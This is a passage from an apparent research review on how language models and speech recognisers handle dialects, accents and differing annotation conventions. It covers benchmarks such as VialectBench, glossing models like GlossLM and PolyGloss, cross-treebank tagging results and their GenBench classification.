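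Translators can also change the meaning by accident. Two reviewers checked every translation in VialectBench, a Vietnamese test. They judged that 72.1% fully preserved the meaning, 21.4% partly did and 6.5% did not. Only 58.4% were fully authentic as dialect. If the translations that did not preserve the meaning stayed in the test unchanged, they could account for some of the models' errors.

Researchers can use rules to study one level of language at a time. *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation* (2024) uses artificial dialects of seven languages, in which the researchers separately altered sounds, word forms or vocabulary by controlled amounts. Nobody speaks these dialects, but they show which kind of change harms a model's performance.

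Rules for real dialects can be no more accurate than the feature list they are based on. Oh and colleagues asked native-speaker linguists to rate how common each eWAVE feature is in their own variety, and the ratings matched the database for only 34% of features. eWAVE also leaves out vocabulary and spelling. For instance, it has a general rule for plural forms of "you", which can assign *y'all* to a speaker who would say *youse*.

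Han (2026), in *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, trained a model to write Korean dialects and found that a score can overstate the model's progress if it counts the same words that were used to make the training data. Some versions learned from real dialect sentences, and others from sentences made by rules that inserted dialect words from a list. Han scored the output by counting dialect words that were all on that list. By one such count, the best rule-trained version improved 119% as much as the version trained on real data, but the figure was 72% when Han compared its output with sentences by human speakers. In a further experiment, Han withheld a fifth of the dialect words from the rules and counted only those words in the output. The model's apparent gain in "dialectness" fell from 92% of the real-data gain to 8%, while its scores on measures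 that didn't use the list hardly changed.

Language models write more fluently than rules, but their output isn't necessarily true to the dialect. *Trans-EnV* (2025) uses a model to apply eWAVE features. In an Irish English example that Oh and colleagues reproduce, it turned "Do you have any tips" into "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators considered archaic. An example in one of its instructions for changing tenses also dropped "yesterday", which led the model to delete other expressions of time. Oh and colleagues used language models for their own data too, but had native-speaker linguists approve the changes. Other native speakers preferred the result to Trans-EnV's in about 99% of comparisons.

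### Six dialect groups of Vietnamese

*How Robust Are LLMs to Vietnamese Dialects?* (Tran, Chau and colleagues, 2026) introduces VialectBench. Speakers rewrote each of 400 standard Vietnamese items in six regional dialects, and the correct answers stayed the same. The items cover recognising emotions, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions.

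The table gives the average loss for ten models. It also gives a perplexity ratio, which is a small language model's perplexity on the dialect version divided by its perplexity on the standard one.

| Dialect group | Points lost | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Northern | −0.42 (a gain) | 0.93 |
| Southern | 1.81 | 1.49 |
| Thanh Hoa | 2.23 | 1.91 |
| Da Nang to Binh Thuan | 2.44 | 1.90 |
| Nghe An and Ha Tinh | 4.73 | 2.73 |
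| Quang Binh to Hue | 6.17 | 3.33 |

The average loss is 2.82 percentage points. Tran and colleagues write all these figures with a percent sign, but they are differences between two percentages. The ten models averaged 62.2% on standard Vietnamese, so in relative terms the average loss is 4.5% and the largest is 9.9%.

The gain on Northern Vietnamese is fewer than two items in 400, which may be due to chance. There was little reason to expect a loss, because standard Vietnamese is close to the Northern variety.

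Scores fell most on answering questions about a passage, by 8.3 and 9.8 points in the two hardest groups. In this task the question was in dialect but the passage stayed in standard Vietnamese, so the words of the question no longer matched the words near the answer. The same mismatch could easily occur when someone uses their own dialect to ask about an official document.

Losses differed greatly between models, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o lost only about 1 point, while the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, dropped from 38.9 to 17.1 on questions in the hardest dialect. But a model can also lose little because it was already failing in standard Vietnamese. On the inference task, which has three possible answers, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored exactly 33% in standard Vietnamese and in all six dialects, no better than guessing.

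Tran and colleagues chose items with many words that differ between regions, which probably makes the losses larger than they would be for everyday text. GPT-4o was also two years old when they tested it, and the other nine models are small, so today's best models may lose less.

### Text or speech?

Dialects are mainly spoken, so it matters whether a model does better with sound or with writing. Mizumoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Japanese Dialect Robustness Across Speech and Text-based Large Language Models*, had four language models translate 20 Japanese dialects into English, once from text and once from recordings. They measured robustness as a ratio:

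robustness = score on dialect / score on standard Japanese

With BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, robustness was 0.73 to 0.86 for text (a relative loss of 14% to 27%) and 0.64 to 0.78 for speech (a loss of 22% to 36%). With BLEURT, which uses a language model to compare meanings, the losses were only 4% to 12%. Many of the translations from dialect evidently used different words from the reference but had a similar meaning.

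Models that handled a dialect well in writing also tended to handle it well in speech. The BLEU scores for the two forms had a correlation of 0.85 across models and dialects. Tsugaru and Akita, dialects of far northern Honshu, were among the hardest in both.

The German experiments had the opposite result. Blaschke and colleagues trained models to recognise what a user wants from a virtual assistant, such as setting an alarm. Text models did best on Standard German, but speech models generally did best on Bavarian. The exception was mBERT, which kept up with the better speech models and was the only text model whose pretraining data included Bavarian.

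Several things could explain the disagreement. Speech models avoid the problem of unfamiliar spelling, and a model can often guess what a user wants from a few words, whereas a translator needs them all. The Japanese speech comparison was also unfair, because people recorded the dialect sentences but a speech synthesiser produced the standard ones. Some dialects had a robustness well above 1 in speech, which Mizumoto and colleagues attributed to the synthetic voice. All but one of the dialects also seem to have had a single speaker, so an unusually clear or mumbling reader could change a dialect's score.

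### Asking an assistant to send an email

Current commercial models can still lose accuracy. *Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) used Multi-VALUE's rules to rewrite requests to an email assistant in four varieties of English, leaving names, addresses and times unchanged. The main model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, answered questions from an email archive (EnronQA), used software tools during conversations (ToolTalk) and carried out office tasks (WorkBench). The changes in this table are in percentage points.

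| | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on original requests | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |

Seven of the twelve changes were statistically significant: all four on EnronQA, the Indian and Singapore ones on ToolTalk, and the Singapore one on WorkBench. ToolTalk has only 50 conversations, so a loss of 14.7 points amounts to about seven conversations.

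On EnronQA, a search program first had to find the right email, and the model then read the request and the email and wrote an answer. For dialect requests, the search found the right email 0.9 points less often, and the answers were 3.0 points less accurate. Most of the loss therefore arose after the search.

The rules inserted as many dialect features as they could, which Chen and colleagues call a deliberate worst case. Real users would use fewer of these features, but also local words that the rules don't supply. Phrasing mattered more than dialect in one test. The ToolTalk score fell by 22.4 points when users hinted at what they wanted instead of asking for it. Another model, Kimi K2.6, did not score significantly lower on dialect requests in the two tests it was given, although it was less accurate than GPT-5.6 Terra on the original requests.

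### Percentages and percentage points

These studies report their losses in different units, so the next table converts some of them. The Japanese rows are for the Swallow model on one of two sets of sentences, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. The Bavarian row is the average for text models on the MASSIVE test set.

| Test | Standard | Dialect | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
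| Vietnamese, average of six groups | 62.2 | 59.4 | 2.8 | 4.5% |
| Vietnamese, Quang Binh to Hue | 62.2 | 56.0 | 6.2 | 9.9% |
| Indian English, EnronQA | 92.8 | 88.9 | 3.9 | 4.2% |
| Indian English, ToolTalk | 52.7 | 38.0 | 14.7 | 28% |
| Japanese, text | 33.0 | 25.5 | 7.5 | 23% |
| Japanese, speech | 31.4 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 29% |
| Bavarian, text | 93.1 | 59.7 | 33.4 | 36% |

Models can rank differently depending on whether their losses are measured in points or as a share of their scores. The Japanese text model lost about half as many points as the assistant did on ToolTalk, but nearly as large a share of its score.

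Neither unit accounts for guessing. On MASSIVE, a program that always gives the most common answer would score 29.1%. The text models scored 64.0 points above that in Standard German but only 30.6 points above it in Bavarian, so they lost more than half of that lead. For a user, the number of failures may matter most. On EnronQA, a drop of only 3.9 points means that wrong answers rose by about half, from 7.2% to 11.1%.

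### Can a model tell which English it is reading?

Oh and colleagues tested 17 models on conversations in nine national varieties of English. The models had to pick the variety from a list or pick the reply that suited it. The best models were right only about 70% of the time. No model reached 40% for Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly in 33% of cases and called it American in another 31%.

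Oh and colleagues produced these conversations with their own rewriting method, but natural text was difficult too. Qwen3-8B chose the correct option out of nine 38.9% of the time on excerpts from the International Corpus of English, with place names and other giveaways filtered out, compared with 11% for guessing.

Oh and colleagues argue that a model which can't identify a user's dialect can't reliably understand the request. That seems too strong, since a Londoner may understand a Canadian well while thinking she is American. Painter and colleagues expect almost the reverse problem, in which a modern model understands an Australian who writes "arvo" for afternoon, or an Indian customer who asks a shop to "prepone" (bring forward) a delivery, but answers both in American English. Identifying the dialect probably matters most for words like "pants", when each meaning makes sense and you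 need to know where the user is from to tell which is right.

### Racial and regional gaps in speech recognition

The best-known evidence of unequal treatment comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who tested five commercial speech recognisers in 2020. Mojarad and Tang recount that the word error rate for African American speakers was roughly double that for white speakers. The gap was as large when both groups said identical phrases, so Koenecke and colleagues attributed it mainly to the part of the recogniser that processes sound. This is compatible with Mojarad and Tang's finding that a missing *is* or *are* harms recognition, because identical phrases can't differ in grammar and simplified consonants are only one of many differences in pronunciation.

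*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gaps close as recognisers improve, using 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 and eight sets of English recordings. In each set, the study compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between Southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the British and Irish recordings, the newest recogniser still had a gap as large as the average for the whole period.

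Picking the worst accent in each set makes the gaps larger than those for a typical accent. Many of the speakers had also learned English as a second language, and a foreign accent isn't a dialect, so the Irish figure is the most relevant one here. But the study suggests why progress was uneven. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports used data chosen for its variety of accents, so a new model could get much worse for some speakers without its developers noticing. On one set of recordings, the error rate for speakers of English with a Nkore (Ugandan) accent was 65 points higher with MMS than with a version of Whisper released before it.

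Differences in error rates between regions may reflect language as well as dialect. *Voice of India* (2026) reports word error rates from about 4% in Nainital, in the Hindi-speaking north, to 44% in Mannarakkat, in Kerala, but most people in Kerala speak Malayalam, so this gap is between languages. The main Hindi-speaking states and North Bihar make a closer comparison. Districts in those states cluster below 10%, while rates are higher in North Bihar, where many people speak Maithili or Bhojpuri. Linguists usually count these as separate languages, though people have often called them dialects of Hindi.

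### Why do some dialects cost more than others?

One explanation is a dialect's distance from the standard. The Vietnamese results fit this well, since ranking the six groups by perplexity ratio gives the same order as ranking them by loss, except that two nearly tied groups swap places. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026) similarly found Chinese dialects hardest to transcribe when their sounds and writing were furthest from Mandarin.

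Trans-EnV also reports that models' performance drops more on varieties of English further from standard American English, but this result is partly circular. The paper uses eWAVE features both to measure distance and to write the test sentences, so a variety with more unusual features in the database counts as further away and also gets more heavily altered sentences. The correlation might be weaker in text by real speakers.

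A dialect can be unpredictable to a model because of its distance or because the model has seen little of it, and perplexity can't separate these explanations. Dialects are rare in training data. Mojarad and Tang cite an estimate that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in open pretraining collections. mBERT's success on Bavarian suggests that even a modest amount of dialect text helps, although this is evidence from only one model.

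More data of the usual kind may not help much. Mojarad and Tang tested two versions of one recogniser, trained on 250 and 2,500 hours of general English. Ten times as much data lowered the overall error rate by only 1.1 points, and the extra error associated with a missing *is* or *are* was larger in the version with more data (13.6 points compared with 9.7). Equal amounts of dialect data don't guarantee equal results either. Mojarad and Tang cite a study of Irish in which a recogniser still did better on some dialects than others after training on a balanced mixture.

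Arabic is a harder case for both explanations. For *Almieyar*, Ghahroodi, Madkoor and colleagues (2026) recorded speakers of 17 Arabic dialects describing pictures from their own communities, so that no recogniser could have trained on the recordings. Egyptian has more training data than most Arabic dialects, but 8 of the 12 recognisers had their highest error rate on it. Sudanese was comparatively easy. The best recogniser, GPT-4o-transcribe, had a word error rate of 49.7% on Egyptian and 30.6% on Sudanese. But in *Bulbul* (2026), another collection of Arabic dialect speech, Sudanese was one of the two hardest dialects for most models.

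The test may be the reason. Almieyar has about 50 minutes of speech per dialect, and each speaker contributed about that much, so a dialect may have only one or two speakers. As with the Fongbe speakers, the choice of speaker could affect the results a lot, perhaps more than the dialect does.

The same model can get very different results on nominally the same dialect. This table combines word error rates from Almieyar and *Arab Voices* (2026), which tested 14 models on standard and dialectal Arabic.

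| Recordings | Whisper large-v3 | SeamlessM4T-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic (Arab Voices) | 17.9% | 13.1% |
| Gulf Arabic from Kuwait (Arab Voices) | 42.8% | 36.6% |
| Gulf Arabic, five dialects (Almieyar) | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Gulf Arabic, other recordings (Arab Voices) | 86.8% | 63.0% |

Whisper's scores on the two sets of Gulf recordings in Arab Voices differ by 44 points, much more than the 25 points between its scores on Kuwaiti and Modern Standard Arabic. Some of the 44-point difference may come from real variation within the Gulf, but noise, topic and spelling conventions could also contribute.

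Written tests have the same problem. In Blaschke and colleagues' experiments, scores fell by 30.6 to 36.7 points from Standard German to Bavarian on MASSIVE, but by 6.1 to 29.9 points on their other set of requests. Part of the reason is that models already scored lower on the Standard German version of the second set, so their scores had less room to fall.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test models on the same sentences in dialects that are equally far from the standard but have different amounts of training data. Several people per dialect could each record the sentences in both their dialect and the standard, as Blaschke and colleagues' one speaker did. Comparing each person's two scores would then remove most of the effect of their voice and microphone.

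## What happens when a model is used on another documentation project?

Two documentation projects that transcribe the same recording may still spell its words, divide them and label the pieces differently.

### Spelling, segments and labels

Small languages often have no single spelling system. Nahuatl has about two million speakers and 30 recognised varieties in Mexico, and its writers use several competing systems. *A symbolic Perl algorithm for the unification of Nahuatl word spellings* (2025) describes this as a significant challenge for machine learning. *A Survey of Corpora for Germanic Low-Resource Languages and Dialects* (2023) distinguishes four kinds of written data. Some writers use a variety's own standard spelling, some borrow the spelling of a larger relative, some write words as they pronounce them, and linguists use phonetic transcription.

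Some older transcriptions of Ainu spell the word for "god" as *kamui*, while the modern spelling is *kamuy*. A glossing program that looks up whole morphemes would treat the older form as unknown because of this one-letter difference, so the software in *Improving Basic Natural Language Processing Tools for the Ainu Language* converts such spellings to the modern ones.

Teams also divide words differently. A *surface* segmentation keeps the letters of the transcription, so English *leaves* becomes *leave-s*. An *underlying* segmentation restores the basic form of each morpheme, which gives *leaf-s*. In an example from Tsez, a language of the Caucasus, in the PolyGloss paper by Ginn and colleagues, *kidbeqor* becomes *kid-qor*, without the letters *be*. If a model outputs *leave-s* and the project uses *leaf-s*, only the *-s* counts as correct.

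Labels vary even more. In *GlossLM*, Ginn, Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) combined six collections of glossed text into a corpus of about 250,000 different examples in nearly 1,800 languages, and counted 11,493 grammatical labels. Linguists wrote "singular" as SING, SG or S, but some used S for "subject" or for *sustantivo*, Spanish for "noun". S appears 20,855 times, and Ginn and colleagues would have had to check each use in its sentence to find out what it meant.

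A stem's gloss can be a word class, as in the experiment by Ginn and Palmer, or a translation, which may be in different languages in different projects. *A POS Tier Is the Key to Automated Annotation* (2026) describes a corpus of Irabu, a Ryukyuan language of southern Japan. One linguist transcribed and annotated all 774 utterances and translated the stems into Japanese, so a model trained on this corpus learns that linguist's habits.

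### A correct answer that scores zero

The Uspanteko word *xqil* means "we saw it". *GlossAssist* prints it with four morphemes, one of them silent:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | x- | Ø- | q- | il |
| Gloss | COM- | A3S- | E1P- | ver |

The prefix *x-* marks a completed action, the silent Ø stands for "it", *q-* stands for "we", and *ver* is Spanish for "see". A second team that glosses in English and doesn't write silent morphemes might analyse the word just as correctly but gloss it as PFV-1PL.ERG-see. PFV (perfective) also marks a completed action, and 1PL.ERG is another way to write E1P.

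The next table gives the accuracy and morpheme error rate of four possible outputs, scored against the first team's answer.

| Output | Is the analysis right? | Accuracy | Morpheme error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| COM-A3S-E1P-ver | yes | 100% | 0 |
| COM-E1P-ver (no silent morpheme) | yes | 25% | 0.25 |
| PFV-1PL.ERG-see | yes | 0% | 1 |
| COM-A3S-E1S-ver ("I saw it") | no | 75% | 0.25 |

Without the silent morpheme, only COM is still in the right position. The second team's gloss scores 0%, while an output that has "I" in place of "we" scores 75%.

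### Three linguists try GlossLM

Rice and colleagues asked linguists to use GlossLM, which Ginn and colleagues trained on their corpus. GlossLM is the predecessor of PolyGloss, and both models started from ByT5. At the time, GlossLM had the best scores on five of the seven languages in the 2023 glossing competition.

The three linguists worked on Teotitlán del Valle Zapotec (Mexico), Kotiria (north-western Amazon) and Arapaho (United States), and each had at least ten years' experience of glossing their language. Each supplied 25 sentences with English translations. GlossLM glossed the sentences, and the linguists corrected its output according to their preferred conventions. They then answered eight survey questions and gave a 30-minute interview.

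| Language | Examples in GlossLM's training data | chrF++ score |
|---|---|---|
| Arapaho | 36,957 | 79.45 |
| Kotiria | 297 | 15.04 |
| Zapotec | 28 | none, because there were no reference glosses |

The chrF++ score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words an output shares with the correct answer. It gives partial credit for similar labels. For example, a model might write PAST where the answer is PST. PAST contains the letter pairs PA, AS and ST, and PST contains PS and ST. The one shared pair is 1/3 of the output's pairs (precision) and 1/2 of the answer's pairs (recall), and the F1 score combines the two:

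F1 = 2 × (1/3 × 1/2) / (1/3 + 1/2) = 0.4

Accuracy would be zero here. chrF++ counts matching sequences of several lengths, but it gives no credit for PFV in place of COM, or the reverse, because the two labels have no letters in common, even when they mean the same thing.

GlossLM's Arapaho output was evidently close to the correct glosses, but all three linguists, including the Arapaho specialist, said glossing from scratch would be easier and faster than correcting the output. These were impressions after a short task, which Rice and colleagues did not time.

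Only some of the complaints were about another project's conventions. The Zapotec and Kotiria linguists found labels they didn't use or recognise, such as NARR, which puzzled the Kotiria linguist. Rice and colleagues searched the training data and found NARR 314 times in examples whose language was unknown, but never in examples marked as Kotiria. GlossLM may have learned it from a team working on another language. NARR could still have been a reasonable label for the Kotiria word, but a linguist can't check a label without knowing what it means.

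The same two linguists also found that GlossLM's glosses included grammar their languages don't have. It glossed Kotiria as if it had person prefixes, which it lacks. It also marked some Zapotec verbs as third person, although Zapotec expresses this with a noun phrase or an enclitic, a short form that attaches to the word before it. These glosses are wrong under any convention. Rice and colleagues think GlossLM probably applied patterns from languages with more training data.

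All three linguists complained that GlossLM didn't divide words into morphemes. It produced only the gloss line, so they had to work out which label belonged to which part of a word. The Arapaho linguist gave this as the main reason not to use it. The problem comes from the model's design, so it would also occur on the project that supplied the training data. PolyGloss now prints each morpheme next to its label, but its training data mix surface and underlying segmentations, so a linguist may get the kind their project doesn't use.

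The scores do not show how much the change of project worsened the model's performance. GlossLM had about 124 times as many training examples for Arapaho as for Kotiria, so the low Kotiria score could be due to lack of data, unfamiliar conventions or both. Rice and colleagues did not measure how far each linguist's conventions differed from those in the training data. To separate the two causes, a linguist could gloss one set of Arapaho sentences twice, once with the labels from the training data and once with another project's labels, and compare the model's output with both versions.

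GlossLM also had little information about which conventions to follow. Its prompt includes the language, whether the text is segmented and usually a translation, but not the name of the project. All three linguists mentioned Toolbox, an older program that suggests segments and glosses by looking them up in the linguist's database. It can't handle new morphemes, but its suggestions use the linguist's own labels.

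### When two teams annotate one language

A direct test would be to train a glossing model on one team's corpus and test it on another team's corpus of the same language. Such tests seem to be rare. Ginn and colleagues chose the 2023 competition data to evaluate GlossLM partly because its labels follow consistent conventions. This consistency makes models easier to compare, but it removes the shift in conventions that a new project would cause.

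The closest evidence comes from part-of-speech tagging, in which a program labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. Universal Dependencies (UD) is an international collection of *treebanks* (texts annotated with grammatical structure) that share one set of labels. Several languages have treebanks from different teams, which are meant to follow the same guidelines. Documentation projects usually don't have shared guidelines.

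In *How Bad are PoS Taggers in Cross-Corpora Settings?*, Wisniewski and Yvon (2019) trained a tagger on each French treebank and tested it on all of them. The table gives error rates for four of the treebanks.

| Trained on | FTB | GSD | ParTUT | Sequoia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTB | 2.8% | 7.0% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
| GSD | 6.7% | 3.7% | 7.2% | 5.4% |
| ParTUT | 11.2% | 10.9% | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Sequoia | 7.5% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 4.0% |

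Each tagger did best on its own treebank. But the treebanks contain different texts, so unfamiliar words could explain some of the extra errors. To find out how much the annotation mattered, Wisniewski and Yvon searched for identical sequences of words with different labels. Some of these sequences are ambiguous, such as French *la porte*, which can mean "the door" or, in *je la porte*, "carry her". For others, the annotators made different decisions, such as whether to label English *n't* as a particle or an adverb.

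One study treated a sequence as a likely inconsistency if two treebanks had no labelling of it in common. In a comparison of two English treebanks, a manual check of 580 such sequences confirmed 407 (70%) as inconsistencies.

They then checked the repeated sequences that had conflicting labels in two French treebanks and corrected almost 2,000 labels. The error rate on the other team's texts fell from 6.78% to 5.11%, compared with 4.51% on the tagger's own treebank. The corrections therefore removed this share of the gap:

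(6.78 − 5.11) / (6.78 − 4.51) = 1.67 / 2.27 ≈ 74%

This share may be too high. The training treebank appears to be GSD, and the table above gives an error rate of 3.7% on GSD's own texts, not 4.51%. With that figure, the corrections closed only 54% of the gap. Some corrections also fixed plain mistakes rather than differences in convention. But Wisniewski and Yvon could find inconsistencies only in sequences that occurred in both treebanks, so others probably remained. Differences in annotation seem to have caused at least half of this loss, which a researcher could easily have blamed on genre.

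In *Variety delights (sometimes)*, Dömötör, Indig and Nemeskey (2025) ran a similar test on three Hungarian corpora. This table gives the accuracy of their taggers.

| Trained on | ELTE DH | NerKor | Szeged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELTE DH | 98.2% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| NerKor | 94.4% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| Szeged | 92.2% | 93.7% | 98.3% |

The taggers mistagged fewer than 2% of words in their own corpus and 5.0% to 7.8% in the others. The large drops in score were in word classes that the teams had annotated differently. Scores for most common classes, such as nouns and verbs, stayed stable, so the corpora's different mixtures of genres are unlikely to be the main cause.

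Some of these differences were deliberate. In multiword names, the ELTE DH team labelled adjectives as adjectives, while the NerKor team labelled them as part of the name. Other differences arose because linguists disagree about Hungarian grammar. The UD guidelines list four Hungarian auxiliary verbs, but none of the three corpora follows that list, and ELTE DH has no auxiliaries.

The program that converted the ELTE DH and NerKor labels to UD caused further differences. It lists only ten subordinating conjunctions and labels all other conjunctions as coordinating, often wrongly. Simple errors also caused differences. For example, the Szeged corpus always labels ten conjunctions as adverbs.

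Dömötör and colleagues also merged the corpora in pairs and tested each merged tagger on sentences from both corpora. They conclude that merging mostly made the taggers worse. That is true compared with a tagger tested only on its own corpus, but the two were then tested on different sentences. The last column of the next table therefore estimates how the better of the two single-corpus taggers would have done on the sentences from both corpora, by averaging the scores above, weighted by test set size.

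| Corpora | Merged tagger | Better single-corpus tagger |
|---|---|---|
| ELTE DH and NerKor | 98.4% | 97.2% |
| ELTE DH and Szeged | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| NerKor and Szeged | 91.4% | 96.5% |

By this comparison, merging helped in two of the three cases. In the third, it led to a loss of five points. Inconsistent labels alone can hardly explain this, because a tagger that has learned from both teams should still choose the right label some of the time where they disagree. Something else may have gone wrong in that training run.

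Annotation also varies within a single team's work. Wisniewski and Yvon found two identical sentences in the English Web Treebank (EWT) whose first word, "Notice", is labelled as a common noun in one and a proper noun in the other. Of the word sequences found in both EWT's training and test sets, 8.7% had conflicting labels. The figure was 9.1% for sequences EWT shares with the GUM corpus, but 18.8% for those it shares with a *Wall Street Journal* corpus. Some of these conflicts are real ambiguities, but the percentages suggest that moving to another team's corpus may add little inconsistency or a great deal, depending on the team.

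Glossing has the same problem. In the Arapaho data, Ginn and colleagues found one word with three slightly different glosses, including "how.things.are.named" and a version with an X after "how". Under exact matching, a model that outputs one of these gets no credit if the test data use another, even on the project it was trained on.

### Should projects share one set of labels?

If every project used the same labels, a model could more easily apply what it learned from one language to another. Linguists could also search hundreds of languages for a feature such as ergative marking without first learning each team's abbreviations.

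Ginn and colleagues tried to standardise the labels in the GlossLM corpus. The two lead authors matched the 200 most frequent labels, which make up 82.7% of all label uses, to UniMorph, a widely used standard set. They found no clear equivalent for 64 of these, including the labels for demonstratives and clitics, and left them unchanged. They also left ambiguous labels such as S. The share of label uses that follow the standard is therefore lower than 82.7%.

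They then retrained the model on the new labels. Accuracy rose for four of the seven test languages, with the largest gain, 3.0 percentage points, for Lezgi. It stayed the same or fell for Arapaho, Uspanteko and Gitksan. In the later PolyGloss paper, Ginn and colleagues describe this as no evidence of improvement. That is a little too negative for mixed results, although the Lezgi gain could be partly chance because the test set had only 87 sentences.

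The experiment was also a weak test of whether shared labels help a model transfer between projects, because Ginn and colleagues finetuned the model on each language's own corpus and then tested it on more of the same corpus. The finetuning and test labels already followed the same conventions, so standardising them could do little to make them more consistent.

English treebanks provide a better test. Zeldes and Schneider (*Are UD Treebanks Getting More Consistent?*, 2023) studied EWT and GUM, whose maintainers had gradually been making their annotations more consistent with each other. For example, GUM used to count *data-driven* as one word, but its maintainers split it into three units, including the hyphen, to match EWT. Zeldes and Schneider trained parsers on an older and a newer version of the same documents. The scores are the percentage of words that the parser linked to the right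 word with the right grammatical relation.

| Trained on | Tested on | Older version (2.6) | Newer version (2.11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWT | EWT | 90.24 | 90.90 |
| GUM | EWT | 81.78 | 84.27 |
| GUM | GUM | 87.90 | 89.48 |
| EWT | GUM | 83.89 | 84.74 |

The documents were the same in both versions, so the improvements must come from the annotation. On EWT, the gap between the two parsers shrank by about a fifth, from 8.46 points to 6.63. On GUM, though, it grew from 4.01 points to 4.74. The EWT parser improved there too, but the GUM parser improved more, probably because GUM's annotation had also become more internally consistent.

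More consistent annotation therefore helped each parser on the other team's corpus, but most of the gap remained. Genre differences probably account for much of the rest. The corpora also still differed in some annotation choices, such as which word is the head of *Hong Kong*. Training on both corpora was a good compromise. With the newer annotation and the same documents, a joint parser averaged 89.26 over the two test sets, compared with 87.82 for the EWT parser and 86.88 for the GUM parser.

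The main argument against standard labels is that they can erase distinctions a linguist made on purpose. Ginn and colleagues considered changing PRET (preterite) to UniMorph's PST (past), but decided that this would be imprecise and could confuse a specialist in the language. For PolyGloss, they didn't standardise the labels because they couldn't make sure that thousands of examples would keep their annotators' intended meaning. PolyGloss learns the various conventions in its data, and users can adapt it to their own with some further training.

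*LowResourceEval-2019* (2020) describes a competition in analysing the words of small languages. The organisers received several fieldwork corpora, including one of Veps and Karelian, whose annotations were incompatible with each other. They converted all the corpora to the UD format so that competitors could combine the data, but had to drop many grammatical tags to do so. Some linguists objected that the result lacked essential information. However, the conversion also made the organisers re-examine difficult cases, and they found mistakes in the original analyses.

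Projects can avoid much of this conflict by keeping their own labels and adding standard ones in a separate layer. Dömötör and colleagues recommend keeping the detailed Hungarian labels alongside the UD ones, and the GlossLM corpus is available in both original and standardised forms. A program can easily change every PRET to PST, but if the original labels are gone, a linguist has to go back to the texts to find out which past tenses were preterites.

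## Where do the four shifts fall in the GenBench taxonomy?

A new documentation project can change the correct gloss for a sentence, while a new genre or speaker mostly changes which sentences occur. The four shifts therefore can't all have the same GenBench classification. This table is for a typical experiment, in which researchers finetune a model on one collection of texts and test it on another.

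| Shift | Generalisation type | Shift type | Source | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | cross-domain | covariate | naturally occurring | finetune train–test |
| Speaker | cross-domain, or robustness if similar speakers are merely rare in training | covariate | naturally occurring | finetune train–test |
| Dialect | cross-domain, or cross-lingual if the dialect is distant | covariate for a classifier, full for a language model | naturally occurring, or generated if someone rewrites standard text | finetune train–test |
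| Documentation project | none fits well; cross-domain is the nearest | label if the texts are the same, otherwise usually full | naturally occurring | finetune train–test |

The locus depends on how researchers use the model, not on which of the four shifts they study. Liu and colleagues trained their speech recognisers from scratch, so their speaker tests have a train–test locus. Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-5.6 Terra without training it, so their dialect test has a pretrain–test locus.

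### The Uspanteko split as a formula

In Ginn and Palmer's experiment, the base distribution covers every sentence in the 27 Uspanteko texts. The input x is a sentence divided into morphemes, y is its sequence of gloss labels, and τ is the genre of its text. Two rules select the data:

f_train(τ) = true if τ is story or history

f_test(τ) = true if τ is personal anecdote or advice

The training and test distributions are then:

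p(x_tr, y_tr) = p(x_base, y_base | τ is story or history)

p(x_tst, y_tst) = p(x_base, y_base | τ is personal anecdote or advice)

Genre alone doesn't define the whole experiment, because Ginn and Palmer also tested the model on 2,128 sentences from stories and histories, which satisfy f_train too. To separate them from the training sentences, τ can include a random number r between 0 and 1 for each sentence. A sentence from a story or history goes into training if r is at most 0.70 (5,049 of 7,177 sentences) and into the familiar test set if r is higher. Since r has nothing to do with the sentence or its labels, it affects neither p(x) nor p(y|x):

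p(x, y | story or history, r ≤ 0.70) = p(x, y | story or history, r > 0.70)

This equality makes the familiar test set in-distribution. The two samples still differ by chance. About 4.3% of the morphemes in the familiar test set never occurred in training, so a few unknown morphemes do not prove a shift.

The rule for pretraining is the same as f_train, because Ginn and Palmer used the same sentences for both stages. Only the outputs changed, from hidden morphemes in pretraining to gloss labels in finetuning. Under GenBench, new parameters for new labels count as a label shift, so strictly there is a label shift between pretraining and finetuning. But the experiment wasn't about that step, so its locus is finetune train–test, not multiple.

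The same split of genres has a different classification for each measurement in the paper:

| Measurement | Output | Shift type | Locus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural model's accuracy | gloss labels | covariate | finetune train–test |
| Lookup's accuracy | gloss labels | covariate by convention, probably full in fact | train–test |
| Perplexity | hidden morphemes | full | train–test |

The lookup has no pretraining. Its input is a single morpheme, so p(y|x) changes if *in* is more often a pronoun in anecdotes than in stories. The perplexity comes from the pretrained model before finetuning. GenBench classifies the locus as train–test when researchers test a language model on its pretraining task.

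Ginn and Palmer marked the source of the shift as naturally occurring on their paper's GenBench evaluation card. Linguists already sort texts by genre, so the split does not seem to belong under "partitioned natural data", even though Ginn and Palmer chose the rule that divided the corpus. Hupkes and colleagues reserve that category for properties along which data would not naturally divide, such as sentence length.

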